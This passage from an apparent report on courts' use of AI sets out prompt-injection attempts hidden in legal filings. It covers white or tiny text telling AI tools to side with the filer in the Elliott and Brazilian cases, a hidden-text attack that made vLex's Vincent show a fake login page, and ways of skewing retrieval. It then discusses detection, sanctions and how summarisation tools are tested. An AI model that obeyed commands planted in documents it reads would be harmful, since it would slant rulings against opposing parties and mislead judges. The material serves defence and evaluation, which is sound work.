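The judges then ignored the hidden command but still granted the courier's appeal, the result it was written to produce. They rejected the evidence of the employer's main witness as biased and awarded the overtime. They discussed the testimony in detail in their ruling, so a reader can check that the evidence supports the result. But if Galileu had missed the command and a model had followed it, the outcome might have looked much the same.

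### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

On 6 August 2026, the Connecticut Superior Court imposed the first known American sanction for hiding instructions to AI in a court filing. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, had asked for a default, a ruling against an opponent who has failed to respond in time, and the chief clerk had refused. On 24 July, Elliott filed a new motion in which he used tiny white text to tell any AI system to agree with him and help reverse the clerk's decision. He included a shorter version of the text in a second filing that day.

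Accounts differ on whether the judge, Walter Spader, or one of his staff first noticed odd white space in the filings. The decision says only that "the Court identified" the text, as quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Elliott knew about the hearing when he hid more text in further filings, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip, with no instructions to software.

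Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not have affected the ruling, but Spader imposed sanctions for the attempt. He does use AI for other work. He had Google's Gemini translate the Parauapebas decision, which he cited because he could find no American decision on the point, and he checked his authorities with Westlaw's AI features.

His main comparison was to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. Courts forbid these even when the message is true, because the opponent must be able to reply. He wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes another comparison from the decision, to a party who has an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial.

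The comparison fits well because the unfairness does not depend on whether the court has a tool. It is less helpful for visible instructions. Spader wrote that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words, and the other side could then have objected. But a badly designed tool might follow a visible instruction as readily as a hidden one.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read his filings. He told 404 Media that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court had no AI system and nobody would find the text, or it had one and the text would prove it. He left out a third, that the tool follows his instructions and the judge reads a slanted summary without noticing. His text also asked the software to take his side, which an honest audit did not require.

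His suspicion is easier to understand than his method. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that American courts differ in their practices on AI review of briefs and do not always make those practices public. He would have had less to audit if the court had given a sentence of reasons in each order and stated publicly what software it uses to read filings.

Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now hand in everything on paper at the clerk's office. He did not fine Elliott or dismiss his case. Elliott replied, through 404 Media, that faint text could still get through if court staff scan the paper. He is partly right. Very small or pale grey type can survive printing and scanning, although a person then has some chance of seeing it. White type disappears when the page is printed, so a scanner cannot recover it.

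### The attempts nobody found

These cases show that people try prompt injection, but not how often, because a successful attempt would leave a normal-looking summary and nobody would report it. Every attempt described above was crude. Both Brazilian ones used white type and a plain command, and Elliott's left gaps on the page that a reader could notice. A more careful attempt would be less likely to appear in a list of cases.

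Brazil seems to have more cases than other countries. According to the Bahia ruling, other Brazilian courts have detected attempts, including the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated another alleged attempt. Brazilian lawyers may be no more likely to cheat than others, since Brazil has a widely used tool that raises an alarm, and courts that never look for hidden text will find very little of it.

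It is equally unclear how often an attempt would work. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT produced a ruling against him and, when asked, a reply that it had detected the hidden text and ignored it. That is encouraging, but it was one test of one product. Nobody reported running the same motion without the hidden text for comparison, and a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what influenced its output. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions experiments by lawyers in which some models quickly detected such text and others did not.

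A court could learn more by searching its own archive. Suppose it checks last year's filings with two methods. The first finds 12 attempts to manipulate the tool, the second finds 15, and nine appear in both sets. The second method therefore found nine of the first method's 12, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all attempts, the total was 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20, and the two methods together found 18 of them. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is probably too low for filings, because both methods will catch the crude attempts and miss the subtle ones, but it is better than counting the cases that reach the newspapers.

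### Influence without hidden text

A party can mislead a court's tool, or the court itself, without hiding anything. The trial order mentioned earlier came from *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia case in which the court refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce. The order relied on two cases that do not exist, and the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted it. In June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

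This did not require any AI system in the trial court to fail, since the invented cases were in plain view. A summarisation tool could make such an error harder to catch. If it repeats a fake citation from the husband's brief, its source link will lead to the page where the citation appears. That confirms only what the lawyer wrote, so the law clerk still has to look up the case. Clerks should also look up the cases cited in proposed orders, since a judge who signs one adopts every citation in it.

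Research tools can pick up bad material from outside the case. Judge Wingate's law clerk used Perplexity, which searches the web, where anybody can publish. A litigant or supporter could post an article describing an invented decision or misstating a real one, and a tool might then cite the article to the court. Often the harm is unintended, as when a blog post copies a fake citation from a court filing and misleads a search tool.

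A research tool that reads only a legal database avoids most of this risk, though the database may still contain faulty judgments. A court that lets its tool search old filings and memos should keep each case's documents separate, or a sentence planted in one case could turn up in the research for another.

A longer filing can also tilt a summary in its author's favour. Suppose the seller's motion in the pump case is split into 200 passages and the dairy's reply into 50, and the tool retrieves the 20 passages that best match a question. If both sides' passages match equally well, the model receives on average 16 from the seller and four from the dairy. The seller gains this advantage without breaking any rule, and could increase its share by repeating its main point under every heading, which good advocates have always done to some extent.

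Sanctions can't solve this, because long filings and repetition are legal, but page limits help. A court can also have the tool summarise each side separately at the same length and retrieve the same number of passages from each. This removes the advantage of volume, but it can overstate a weak case, because a party with one bad argument gets as much space as a party with six good ones.

### What the defences can stop

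The most direct check for hidden text is to compare the text layer with the page as displayed. Software makes an image of each page, reads the visible words from the image and compares them with the text layer. Any words found only in the text layer are worth checking. Bush and Gray recommend this comparison, and Alston & Bird suggest pasting a document's text into a plain text editor, much as the staff in Bahia did. Pasting works for a short appeal, but for a motion of 60,000 words a court needs a program to compare the two versions, because otherwise somebody would have to read all the pasted text.

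The comparison cannot catch a visible instruction, even one in a footnote on page 170. It also depends on character recognition, which makes mistakes on poor scans, and each mistake looks like a small difference between the two versions.

A more drastic option is to turn every page of every filing into an image at intake, discard the original text layer and read the image with optical character recognition. Character recognition cannot read white letters on a white page, whereas a parser can, because it reads the text stored in the file. Some legal commentary gets this wrong, such as Harris Beach Murtha's claim that text extraction picks up every character whatever its colour, "whether through a parser or optical character recognition".

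Conversion removes white type and hidden notes in the file's properties without anyone having to judge whether they are malicious. But it also turns a clean word-processed filing into a scan, which can introduce misread figures and lose words. A blind lawyer may also lose the text and image descriptions that a screen reader needs. The court should therefore give the converted copy only to the AI tool and keep the original on the docket. Keeping the original also preserves the proof that somebody hid an instruction.

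Detection filters use meaning to find language in a filing that seems to address software, so they can in principle catch visible instructions as well as hidden ones. Galileu's alerts in Parauapebas and Bahia show that a filter can work in a functioning court. In Bahia it highlighted two words and staff had to find the rest of the sentence, so alerts need a person to follow them up. The ruling gives no figures for Galileu's missed attempts or false alerts. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt Injection em Petições e o Paradoxo da Integridade Processual*, treat weak detection as a legal problem too, because a failure to detect can breach Brazil's national rules on AI in courts.

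A week before the Parauapebas decision, the courts' intelligence centre (CIJMG) in Minas Gerais, another Brazilian state, published *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026). It suggests cleaning files automatically, using a second AI model to check the first one's output, and telling the tool to ignore any commands in the parties' documents. The last measure costs nothing and probably stops some attempts. But the tool processes that instruction together with the text of the filing, so it may still follow a command in the filing instead. A second model that reads the same filing may also follow that command. The court could reduce that risk by using a different supplier's model or giving the second model only a cleaned copy.

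CIJMG also says that chambers staff neutralise any command that gets past the filters when they read the output fully and critically. That is too optimistic, because a command can make the tool leave something out, and staff will not discover the omission by reading the summary alone. Lee and Wood conclude that a court should check documents as they come in, since the output cannot show whose instructions the model followed.

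The most dependable protection is to give the tool as little power as possible. Lee and Wood describe research from December 2025 by the security firm PromptArmor on Vincent, the AI assistant in the legal research platform vLex. Text hidden in a document made Vincent display a fake login page that could have collected users' passwords. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it. A stolen password could do more harm than a slanted summary of one case, because it could open every file that a law clerk can see.

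Bush and Gray explain that the risk is greatest when a tool can read sensitive data, receives documents from outsiders and can send information out. A court's summarisation tool often needs the first two but seldom the third, so the court can block it from sending email, opening web addresses or displaying anything except plain text. The tool should also have no access to files from other cases. With these limits, a command hidden in a filing could still distort a summary but could do little else.

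This protection is harder to apply to docketing software, because its job is to take action. If the software uses a language model to classify filings, a party might word a filing to cause the model to treat a late document as timely or a public one as urgent. The court can restrict the model to a fixed list of document types and have a separate program calculate deadlines from the time stamp, which the filer cannot edit. A court clerk should review any action that would seal a document, reject it or change its place in the queue before it takes effect.

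Rules and sanctions target the filer. Spader pointed out that Connecticut's AI rule, adopted in June 2026, requires people to verify what a tool produces but does not address manipulation of what goes into it. Lee and Wood think most current AI policies have the same gap. Courts can punish hidden instructions without a new rule, as Spader did under his general authority over proceedings and the existing duty of good faith. A short, explicit ban would still be useful as a warning to people without lawyers, who may think of hidden instructions as a prank.

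The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of getting caught. The Parauapebas fine was 84,250 reais, or 10% of the claim, which implies a claim of about 842,500 reais. If hidden text raised the chance of winning such a claim by two percentage points, it would be worth 16,850 reais on average, and the fine would outweigh that only if the chance of detection were above 20%. For most lawyers, the threat to their licence is a stronger deterrent than the fine. Someone without a licence has less to lose, and Elliott kept hiding text after an express warning. The Bahia case is not evidence about deterrence, because the appeal was dated 6 May, six days before the Parauapebas decision.

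The opposing party can also act as a check, because it receives the same file as the court, has a strong reason to inspect it, and knows which facts a summary should mention. Showing summaries to the parties could therefore also help detect manipulation, since an opponent may notice a distortion even if nobody has found its cause. This check is absent when the other side doesn't take part. The defendant in Parauapebas never appeared, and a party requesting default is claiming that the other side has not responded. Courts should have a person read the full filing before granting an undefended claim, regardless of the filters' results.

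CNJ (2026), a technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice to the courts it supervises, combines several of these measures, covering prevention, detection, auditing and incident response. This is sensible because each measure misses something that another may catch. Small courts will find it hard to do everything. For them, restricting the tool's powers and converting its copy of each file are probably the best places to start, because neither depends on somebody recognising an attack.

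### False alarms and innocent filers

Many files contain invisible text for harmless reasons. It may be the recognised text behind a scan, the words under a bad redaction, image descriptions that accessibility software adds for blind readers, or old text left over from a template. Bush and Gray therefore advise treating a flag as a reason to look at the document, not as proof of an attack.

The table uses invented figures for a court that receives 100,000 filings a year, of which ten contain a deliberate hidden instruction. One filter flags any substantial hidden text, while the other flags hidden text only if it reads like an instruction to software. Staff spend ten minutes on each alert.

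| | Any hidden text | Hidden text that reads like an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attempts caught | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of innocent filings flagged | 5% | 0.05% |
| Innocent filings flagged | 5,000 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.2% | 14% |
| Staff time | 835 hours | 10 hours |

The broader filter catches one more attempt but takes 825 more hours. Staff who see more than 550 false alarms for every real one will also start to dismiss alarms without checking them. Most courts would do better with the narrower filter, provided they also convert the tool's copy of each file so that an instruction the filter misses is less likely to reach the model.

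Even the narrower filter would flag some innocent documents. A motion asking the court to punish an opponent for prompt injection has to quote the offending text. Spader's decision reproduces Elliott's instructions in full, so the filter could flag any filing that attaches it as an exhibit. A filer may also not have written the document, as when a tenant submits a contract that the landlord wrote. Melo & Alcântara distinguish a filer's intention from the effect on the software, and a court has to do the same before it punishes anyone.

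CIJMG's advice is inconsistent here. It suggests that before fining a party for an offence against the dignity of justice, the judge should ask whether the filing contains a hidden command. But its sample instructions for AI tools tell the tool to name the party and the lawyer, and to draft a section that imposes the maximum fine and refers the lawyer to the bar and the prosecutors. A judge who opens that draft starts from a finding of guilt that no person has checked. It would be safer for the tool to report only the page and the text of any hidden command.

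False alarms will probably affect some filers more than others. People without lawyers are more likely to scan papers on a phone, reuse a template from the internet or combine files with free software, and any of these can leave stray text in the file. A filer who relies on accessibility software could have every document flagged. A court should therefore count alerts separately for these groups.

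The alert should go first to someone outside the judge's chambers. If the flagged text turns out to be harmless, the judge need never hear that the software flagged a party's filing. If it looks deliberate, the court can show the text to both sides and ask the filer to explain it. The court should keep the original filing date during the review so that the check doesn't cause anyone to miss a deadline.

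## How courts have tested the tools and what adequate testing requires

Before a court relies on a tool that summarises filings, it needs to know how often the tool leaves out or distorts something important in the kinds of case it hears. Few courts have published anything that would help answer this. The fullest account comes from Québec, where judges tried AI on narrower tasks. Two courts in California are testing a product that summarises motions, but have released no accuracy figures.

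### Nine narrow assistants in Québec

Between 8 December 2025 and 16 March 2026, 22 judges of Québec's Superior Court used nine AI assistants, which the court calls agents. According to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 42 judges had volunteered. The court grouped them by field of law, district and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random from within these groups. This made the participants more varied than a few enthusiasts would have been, although all were volunteers.

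One agent revised texts, one translated between French and English, one corrected the format of citations and one helped with computer problems. Four others each searched a single statute, such as the Criminal Code, and the last searched the court's internal guide to family law. The court switched off web browsing and set these five research agents to quote word for word from the texts it had loaded.

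One group of judges had the agents throughout, another lost them before the end, and a third received them late. Staggering access this way lets researchers compare the same people with and without a tool. The court had also planned a control group of judges without access, but dropped it because weekly meetings and individual support left too little time to run one properly.

The judges used the agents in 893 sessions. Of these, 479 were with the writing assistant, 154 with the translator and 187 with the five research agents combined. Nineteen judges answered the final survey: 84% said the agents had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 74% found the responses reliable enough for preparatory work. Four said the agents had sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction. The court did not time the work, so its only evidence on efficiency is the judges' impressions.

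Only one of the six judges who lost access described the experience as positive, compared with all seven who kept it throughout and five of the six who started late. The court concludes that continuity matters more than an early start, and recommends giving everyone uninterrupted access at the same time in future. With groups this small, one judge's answer changes a group's result by 14 to 17 percentage points. Giving everyone access at the same time would also remove the court's only comparison group.

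The court writes that use of every agent grew, and treats this as a sign of lasting adoption, but its own table shows that use of the Criminal Code agent fell by 15% and use of the bankruptcy agent by 45%. These two had only 17 and 11 sessions, so the falls may mean little, but the claim is still wrong. A shorter public version, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), gives 94% as the average engagement rate for the whole platform. In the full report, 94% is the rate for the writing assistant, and the rate for the Criminal Code agent is 41%. Readers can find these mistakes only because the court published the full table.

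### Ten questions for each agent

The project team checked the quality of the answers by writing 90 test questions, ten for each agent, and marking the results itself. The court acknowledges that the questions were idealised and that the marks reflected the "subjective expectations of their author". The tester could send a follow-up prompt when a first answer was incomplete, so a judge who asks only once may get a worse answer than the scores indicate.

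| Research agent | Sessions | Average score out of 10 | Exact quotation | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code of Québec | 54 | 9.0 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act | 11 | 9.0 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | 8.9 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Criminal Code | 17 | 7.8 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Family law guide | 38 | 7.0 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

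All 50 answers quoted the expected provision exactly, which is a very good result because one misplaced word can change a provision's legal meaning. But 19 of the 50 were incomplete, even though the tester could ask again. The family law agent did worst on completeness, which the court attributes partly to a lack of analytical structure in its answers. But the agent was designed to reproduce passages without synthesis, so its 40% completeness score may reflect the marking as much as the tool.

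The translator averaged 9.8 and the writing assistant 9.3. The citation agent got nine answers right and then invented the first name of a journal article's author, for which the team gave it zero. (Nine tens and a zero average 9.0, although the court reports 8.8.)

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all sessions and tests, and calls the problem marginal. This figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the British evidence, criticises a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in a UK government department for the same reason. Staff there had to recall whether they had seen a hallucination, and 22% said they had, but it is unknown how many hallucinations the others missed.

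The Québec pilot did not test a summarisation tool, which is its main limit for courts that want to buy one. The pilot court set the agents to refuse requests to summarise long texts. It also told judges not to enter confidential or personal information from current cases, partly because it could not guarantee that all processing would take place in Canada. Yet six of the 19 judges (32%) reported using the agents to summarise texts or documents. They may have summarised short or public documents, which the rules allowed, or found a way around the refusals.

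The court cannot easily find out which, because only the judge can see the history of a conversation. The court says this design protects confidentiality, and judges would probably have used the agents less if administrators could read their conversations. But the design also prevents the court from checking a sample of answers in normal use.

The pilot's most useful lesson for other courts is that a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves after it has been tested. Shortly before launch, the supplier updated the underlying model from what the court calls GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. The agents' behaviour changed so much that the team retested all nine and postponed the launch by several weeks. Later bugs interrupted the service and forced the team to reconfigure some agents. The court now recommends testing after every platform update, giving users a fast way to report problems, and having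 a formal procedure for suspending an agent.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began a trial of the AI tool Learned Hand in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters. The Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reports that the output links to source material in the case file. The trial should run into early 2027, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

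Riverside County's agreement is much smaller, at $10,000. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access, and they mostly use the tool to draft research memos. The court does not use it for tentative rulings. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said the main question was whether the tool helps staff. That is a reasonable starting point, but staff can find a summary helpful without knowing what it omits.

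Learned Hand's Deep Verify feature compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites. This should catch some invented facts and misquotations, but like source links, it cannot reveal omissions.

The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, said in a Business Wire press release that the Los Angeles court had put the product through "a rigorous evaluation". The company had published no test results by late May, when CalMatters reported on the trials. Neither court appears to have published accuracy figures since.

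Los Angeles evaluates the tool every quarter. A spokesperson said the court holds it to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These are good standards, but officials would not describe in detail what result would justify extending the tool to criminal or family cases. Riverside has no such criteria either, and without them a court can call almost any quarterly result a success.

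It is also unclear which cases the Los Angeles trial uses. The spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, separately from live cases, and is months or years away from implementing such a tool. The contract, however, permits tests on live cases. According to KFI AM 640, officials say that judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. That rule would serve no purpose if every motion in the trial were already decided, though it may be meant for a later phase. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know of any testing on their cases.

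Decided motions are the right material for a first test, because a mistake cannot hurt anyone and the court can compare the summary with what its own attorneys found. If each of the six judges had tested the tool on ten decided motions, the court would have 60 results. Other courts would learn more from a one-page table of the errors than they have from the press coverage.

### Evaluations in Britain

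Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in use or in development in or around the UK justice system, and found a public evaluation for seven. Of the 27 tools already live, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, all on tools the government had developed itself. Academics carried out another three, and a vendor commissioned the last.

The courts have published even less. Sargeant lists seven tools in the courts service of England and Wales, and only one has had any evaluation. That evaluation, from 2020, covered software that sorts the documents lawyers must disclose to each other. About 85% of the practitioners who replied said the software did not save costs, but they were a self-selected group.

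Trials outside the courts show why time savings should be measured properly. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff reported that Copilot saved them 0.8 hours on each research summary, but the evaluators found no evidence that these savings had made the department more productive. A police force in Hertfordshire tried AI-written witness statements and saved no time on calls or reports because the drafts needed so much correction.

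None of the British evaluations of deployed tools examined whether human oversight works, although official policy treats it as the main safeguard. The Home Office study of asylum summaries described earlier is the closest British evidence on summarisation. There is also little public information on the accuracy of India's research assistant and Brazil's Galileu.

### A test for summaries of civil motions

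Courts can test these tools better using existing methods. A test should begin with a written description of one use. For example, research attorneys might summarise civil motions with the tool, but read both sides' arguments in full and use the summary to navigate the exhibits. This description excludes draft orders and prisoners' petitions, so a good result would not justify using the tool for either.

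The court then lists the errors that could change a decision. For a motion for summary judgment, these include leaving out an exhibit that contradicts the moving party, presenting an allegation as fact and dropping an exception from a contract term. Minor errors, such as a wrong page number, belong on a separate list.

Test files should be drawn at random from decided cases, because staff who choose them will tend to pick tidy files or notoriously bad ones. The sample should keep the bad scans, handwriting and mislabelled exhibits that the tool will have to process in daily work. It also needs extra motions from cases where a party has no lawyer, because a random sample may contain too few to reveal a problem with how the tool handles them.

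A tool tested on a decided case can copy the judge's view of what mattered if the order is still in the file. Removing the order helps, but the model's training data may include the decision if it was published. Recent and unpublished decisions are therefore better test material than well-known ones.

For each motion, two experienced attorneys who don't know the outcome read the filings and agree on the points a good summary must contain. They then mark two summaries, one by the tool and one by a member of staff, without knowing which is which. Both summaries should use the same template and be about the same length. The attorneys can also guess who wrote each one. If they are nearly always right, the marking was not really blind.

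Comparing the tool with staff helps to interpret its error rate. If the tool omits a material point in 6% of summaries and staff do so in 9%, rejecting the tool for being imperfect would make little sense. But a clerk who writes a summary has also read the file, and may remember an email the summary left out when the judge asks about it. A later stage of the test therefore has to compare a clerk who uses the tool with one who works without it.

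Manipulated filings need a separate test. The court can take 30 of the motions, add hidden or visible instructions to copies, and compare the tool's summaries of the clean and altered versions. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the testers should run each version several times. Otherwise they might mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an instruction. The court should leave these results out of the main error rate, because nobody knows how common such filings will be.

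The court should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result. It might require no invented testimony, a low rate of material omissions, and a minimum time saving after counting the time staff spend checking. It should also decide in advance what happens if the tool passes on one measure and fails on another, because a court that has spent months on a product will be under pressure to treat any mark the tool missed as unimportant.

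### How many motions to test

Ten good summaries prove very little. Suppose the tool produces a faulty summary with probability p, and that the motions are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no faulty summaries among n motions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten motions, p is about 26%. A tool that fails on one motion in four would make no errors on a ten-motion test about 6% of the time. For larger samples, p is close to 3 divided by the number of motions.

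| Motions tested | Highest plausible error rate if no summary is faulty (95% confidence) | Most faulty summaries that still show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Too few motions to show it |
| 50 | 6% | Too few motions to show it |
| 100 | 3% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 8 |

The same formula applies to the Québec results. Each research agent quoted correctly on all ten of its questions, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. Pooling all 50 questions lowers the limit to about 6%, but only if the five agents are equally reliable. The citation agent's one invention in ten answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. The agents may well be much better than these limits suggest, but the court didn't ask enough questions to know.

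A sample of 300 motions is large enough for a useful pass mark: if at most eight summaries are faulty, the court can be 95% confident that the tool's true error rate is below 5%. But a tool with a true error rate of 3% would produce nine faulty summaries on average and fail more than half the time. A court that considers 3% acceptable should test more motions or set a less strict pass mark.

The overall result is weak evidence of how well the tool handles small groups. If people without lawyers are involved in a tenth of the motions, a random sample of 300 motions contains only about 30 from that group. Even if the tool makes no mistakes on those 30, its error rate for the group could be almost 10%. Adding 70 motions of this kind brings the group to 100 and the whole test to 370. The extra 70 should count only towards the group's result, because they would distort the overall rate.

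The motions also have to differ enough from one another. Thirty debt claims from one law firm, built on the same template, provide much less information than 30 motions from different firms. If the tool handles the template well, it will pass all 30 for the same reason.

### From test files to daily work

Escott (2024), in *Exploring AI at High-Risk legal Institutions*, recommends that Canadian courts start in a secure environment with a trusted group of users, have experts evaluate the results, and only then decide what to deploy widely. After a summarisation tool has been tested on decided cases, the next step is to run it alongside normal work. It summarises new motions as they arrive, but the law clerk and judge do not see the summaries until they have finished their own work on the motion. This tests the tool on current scans and confused exhibit labels without influencing a decision.

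Running the tool in the background cannot show how people behave with the summary in front of them. The court could then let clerks use it on a random half of suitable motions, for example those with an even case number. It would record the time from opening the file to finishing the memo, including checks, and have other attorneys mark the memos blind. Only this stage measures whether the tool saves time without making the work worse.

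A pass is valid only for the version the court tested. Sargeant points out that a newer model can improve on some tasks and get worse on others, and that a supplier can also change the instructions, filters or document store used with it. Learned Hand combines models from three companies, so an update by any of them could change its summaries. A retest takes much less work than the original test because the court already has the files and the lists of material points. If marking a new summary takes ten minutes, marking all 370 takes about 62 hours. The court could begin with the 60 hardest motions, which would take ten hours, and stop there if the new version fails.

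An update can change which motions a tool fails on without changing the total number of failures. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on eight motions, but only two of these are the same, so the new version fails on six that the old one handled correctly. If all six involve handwritten exhibits, the court should not accept the update merely because the total is unchanged.

A court that monitors a tool in use needs a rule for when to act. Suppose 2% of the tool's summaries are faulty, and each month the court fully checks 20 summaries at random and suspends the tool if two or more are faulty. Even if the tool had not changed, the court would find two or more faulty summaries in about 6% of months. If an update raised the true rate to 10%, the court would suspend the tool within one month 61% of the time, and within two months 85% of the time. If the average motion and its exhibits take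 an hour to read, the checks take 20 hours a month. With a larger sample, the court would find problems sooner but spend more time checking.

A court should stop using the tool at once after some events, such as disclosing a sealed document, following an instruction in a party's filing or inventing testimony, whatever the monthly count. McClory-Tiarks (2026), a study of AI in probation, supports a similar arrangement, with a mandatory assessment before adoption and a review process that can withdraw a tool when harm emerges. A court should name the person who can suspend its tool, and give that person no responsibility for meeting backlog targets. It must also keep enough staff who can work without the tool, because otherwise people will be reluctant to switch it off.

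Logs let the court find and deal with the cases affected by a fault in the tool. If staff learn in June that an update in April made the tool ignore footnotes, they need a list of every motion it has summarised since the update. Clerks can then reread the files in open cases, and the court can tell the parties in closed ones. The log should record the tool's version, the source files, the summary and who used it. Users also need a simple way to report errors and near misses, with no penalty for admitting that they almost missed something.

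In Québec, judges' conversations are private, so this kind of monitoring would have to be designed differently. One solution is an auditor who works for the judiciary and can read a random sample, but may report only on errors, not on individual judges.

### Who should test, and what contracts must allow

Vendors should test their products and publish the results, since they know the products best and can run thousands of tests cheaply. But they have an interest in a good score and don't know which points matter to a particular court. Sargeant warns that optimism bias is hard to avoid even in internal government evaluations. A team that has spent a year introducing a tool may want it to succeed almost as much as the vendor does.

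A court has the files and understands the work, but it may lack the skills to test the tools. Québec's Superior Court needs the provincial justice ministry's approval even to hire an AI specialist. It was also reluctant to let the ministry help configure the AI agents, because the government should not influence, even indirectly, what judges read. The same concern applies to testing, since the government is a party in many court cases.

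*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Olivia Martin and Daniel Ho, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. Such a facility could employ specialists whom no single court could afford, and could hold confidential files that an outside laboratory should not receive. The best arrangement is probably for the vendor to run the early tests, a judicial body of this kind to run the main one, and each court to check the tool on its own cases. A university or another outside group could audit the method and mark some of the summaries again.

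To test a tool adequately, a court needs a contract that lets it test the product, publish the results and share them with other courts. It also needs to know which models the product uses, and to be told of changes early enough to retest. Where possible, the vendor should keep the old version available until the new one passes. Vendors that rent models from larger companies cannot always promise this, because those companies withdraw old versions. In that case, the court should be able to suspend use of the product without paying for the months it is not in use.

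The contract should limit use to the task that the court has tested. The Los Angeles contract already covers some criminal motions, although the trial is in the civil division. The court does not have to use the tool for those motions, but requiring a separate agreement for each new use would give it an occasion to ask for evidence. Vendors should also have to report security incidents and serious errors found by other customers, so that courts learn of faults already discovered elsewhere.

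### What a small court can afford

Full testing is expensive. Suppose an average motion with its exhibits takes an hour to read. Two graders spend a combined three hours on it: two reading it, and one agreeing on the material points and marking the summaries. A third person spends two hours reading the file and writing a summary for comparison. At five hours a motion, 370 motions take 1,850 hours, about a year's work for one attorney. If an hour costs $100, the test costs $185,000, which is almost 60% of the Los Angeles contract and more than 18 times the Riverside one.

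Supporters of quick adoption can fairly object that this delays help for people already waiting. A model's maker may also replace it before a year-long test ends. Escott notes that deciding not to change also carries risk. Sargeant accepts that models may change faster than conventional research can follow and suggests adding quicker rounds of testing, but warns that these are less reliable than a full evaluation.

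Courts could address much of this objection by sharing the work. Klapper says that court systems in ten states already use Learned Hand. If ten such systems divided the 1,850 hours equally and worked at the same time, each would contribute 185 hours, or about five weeks of one attorney's time. Other courts and competing vendors could then use the finished test set with a fraction of the effort. Meanwhile, courts could start with simpler uses, such as searching an exhibit for every mention of a date.

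Part of a shared test set has to stay secret, because a vendor that has seen all the questions can tune its product to them. The courts should also replace some of the motions each year, as laws and filing habits change. They would have to settle how to handle confidential files first, since a file that one court may read is not automatically open to nine others. Using only public filings would avoid that problem but leave out sealed exhibits.

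A shared result also cannot show how a tool handles one county's forms or the handwriting in its jail petitions. A small clerk's office could test the tool on 30 of its own recent filings, which would take one experienced person 45 hours at an hour and a half each. Even if the tool made no serious errors on those filings, its true rate of serious errors could still be almost 10%, so the local test cannot replace the shared one. But it would have a good chance of revealing a gross failure, such as an inability to read the stamp the office puts on every page.

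An office that cannot spare even 45 hours should not use the tool to summarise filings for a judge, because it will not have time to monitor the summaries either. It can still use software for routine docketing if staff check a sample of the entries and can correct them before anyone relies on them.
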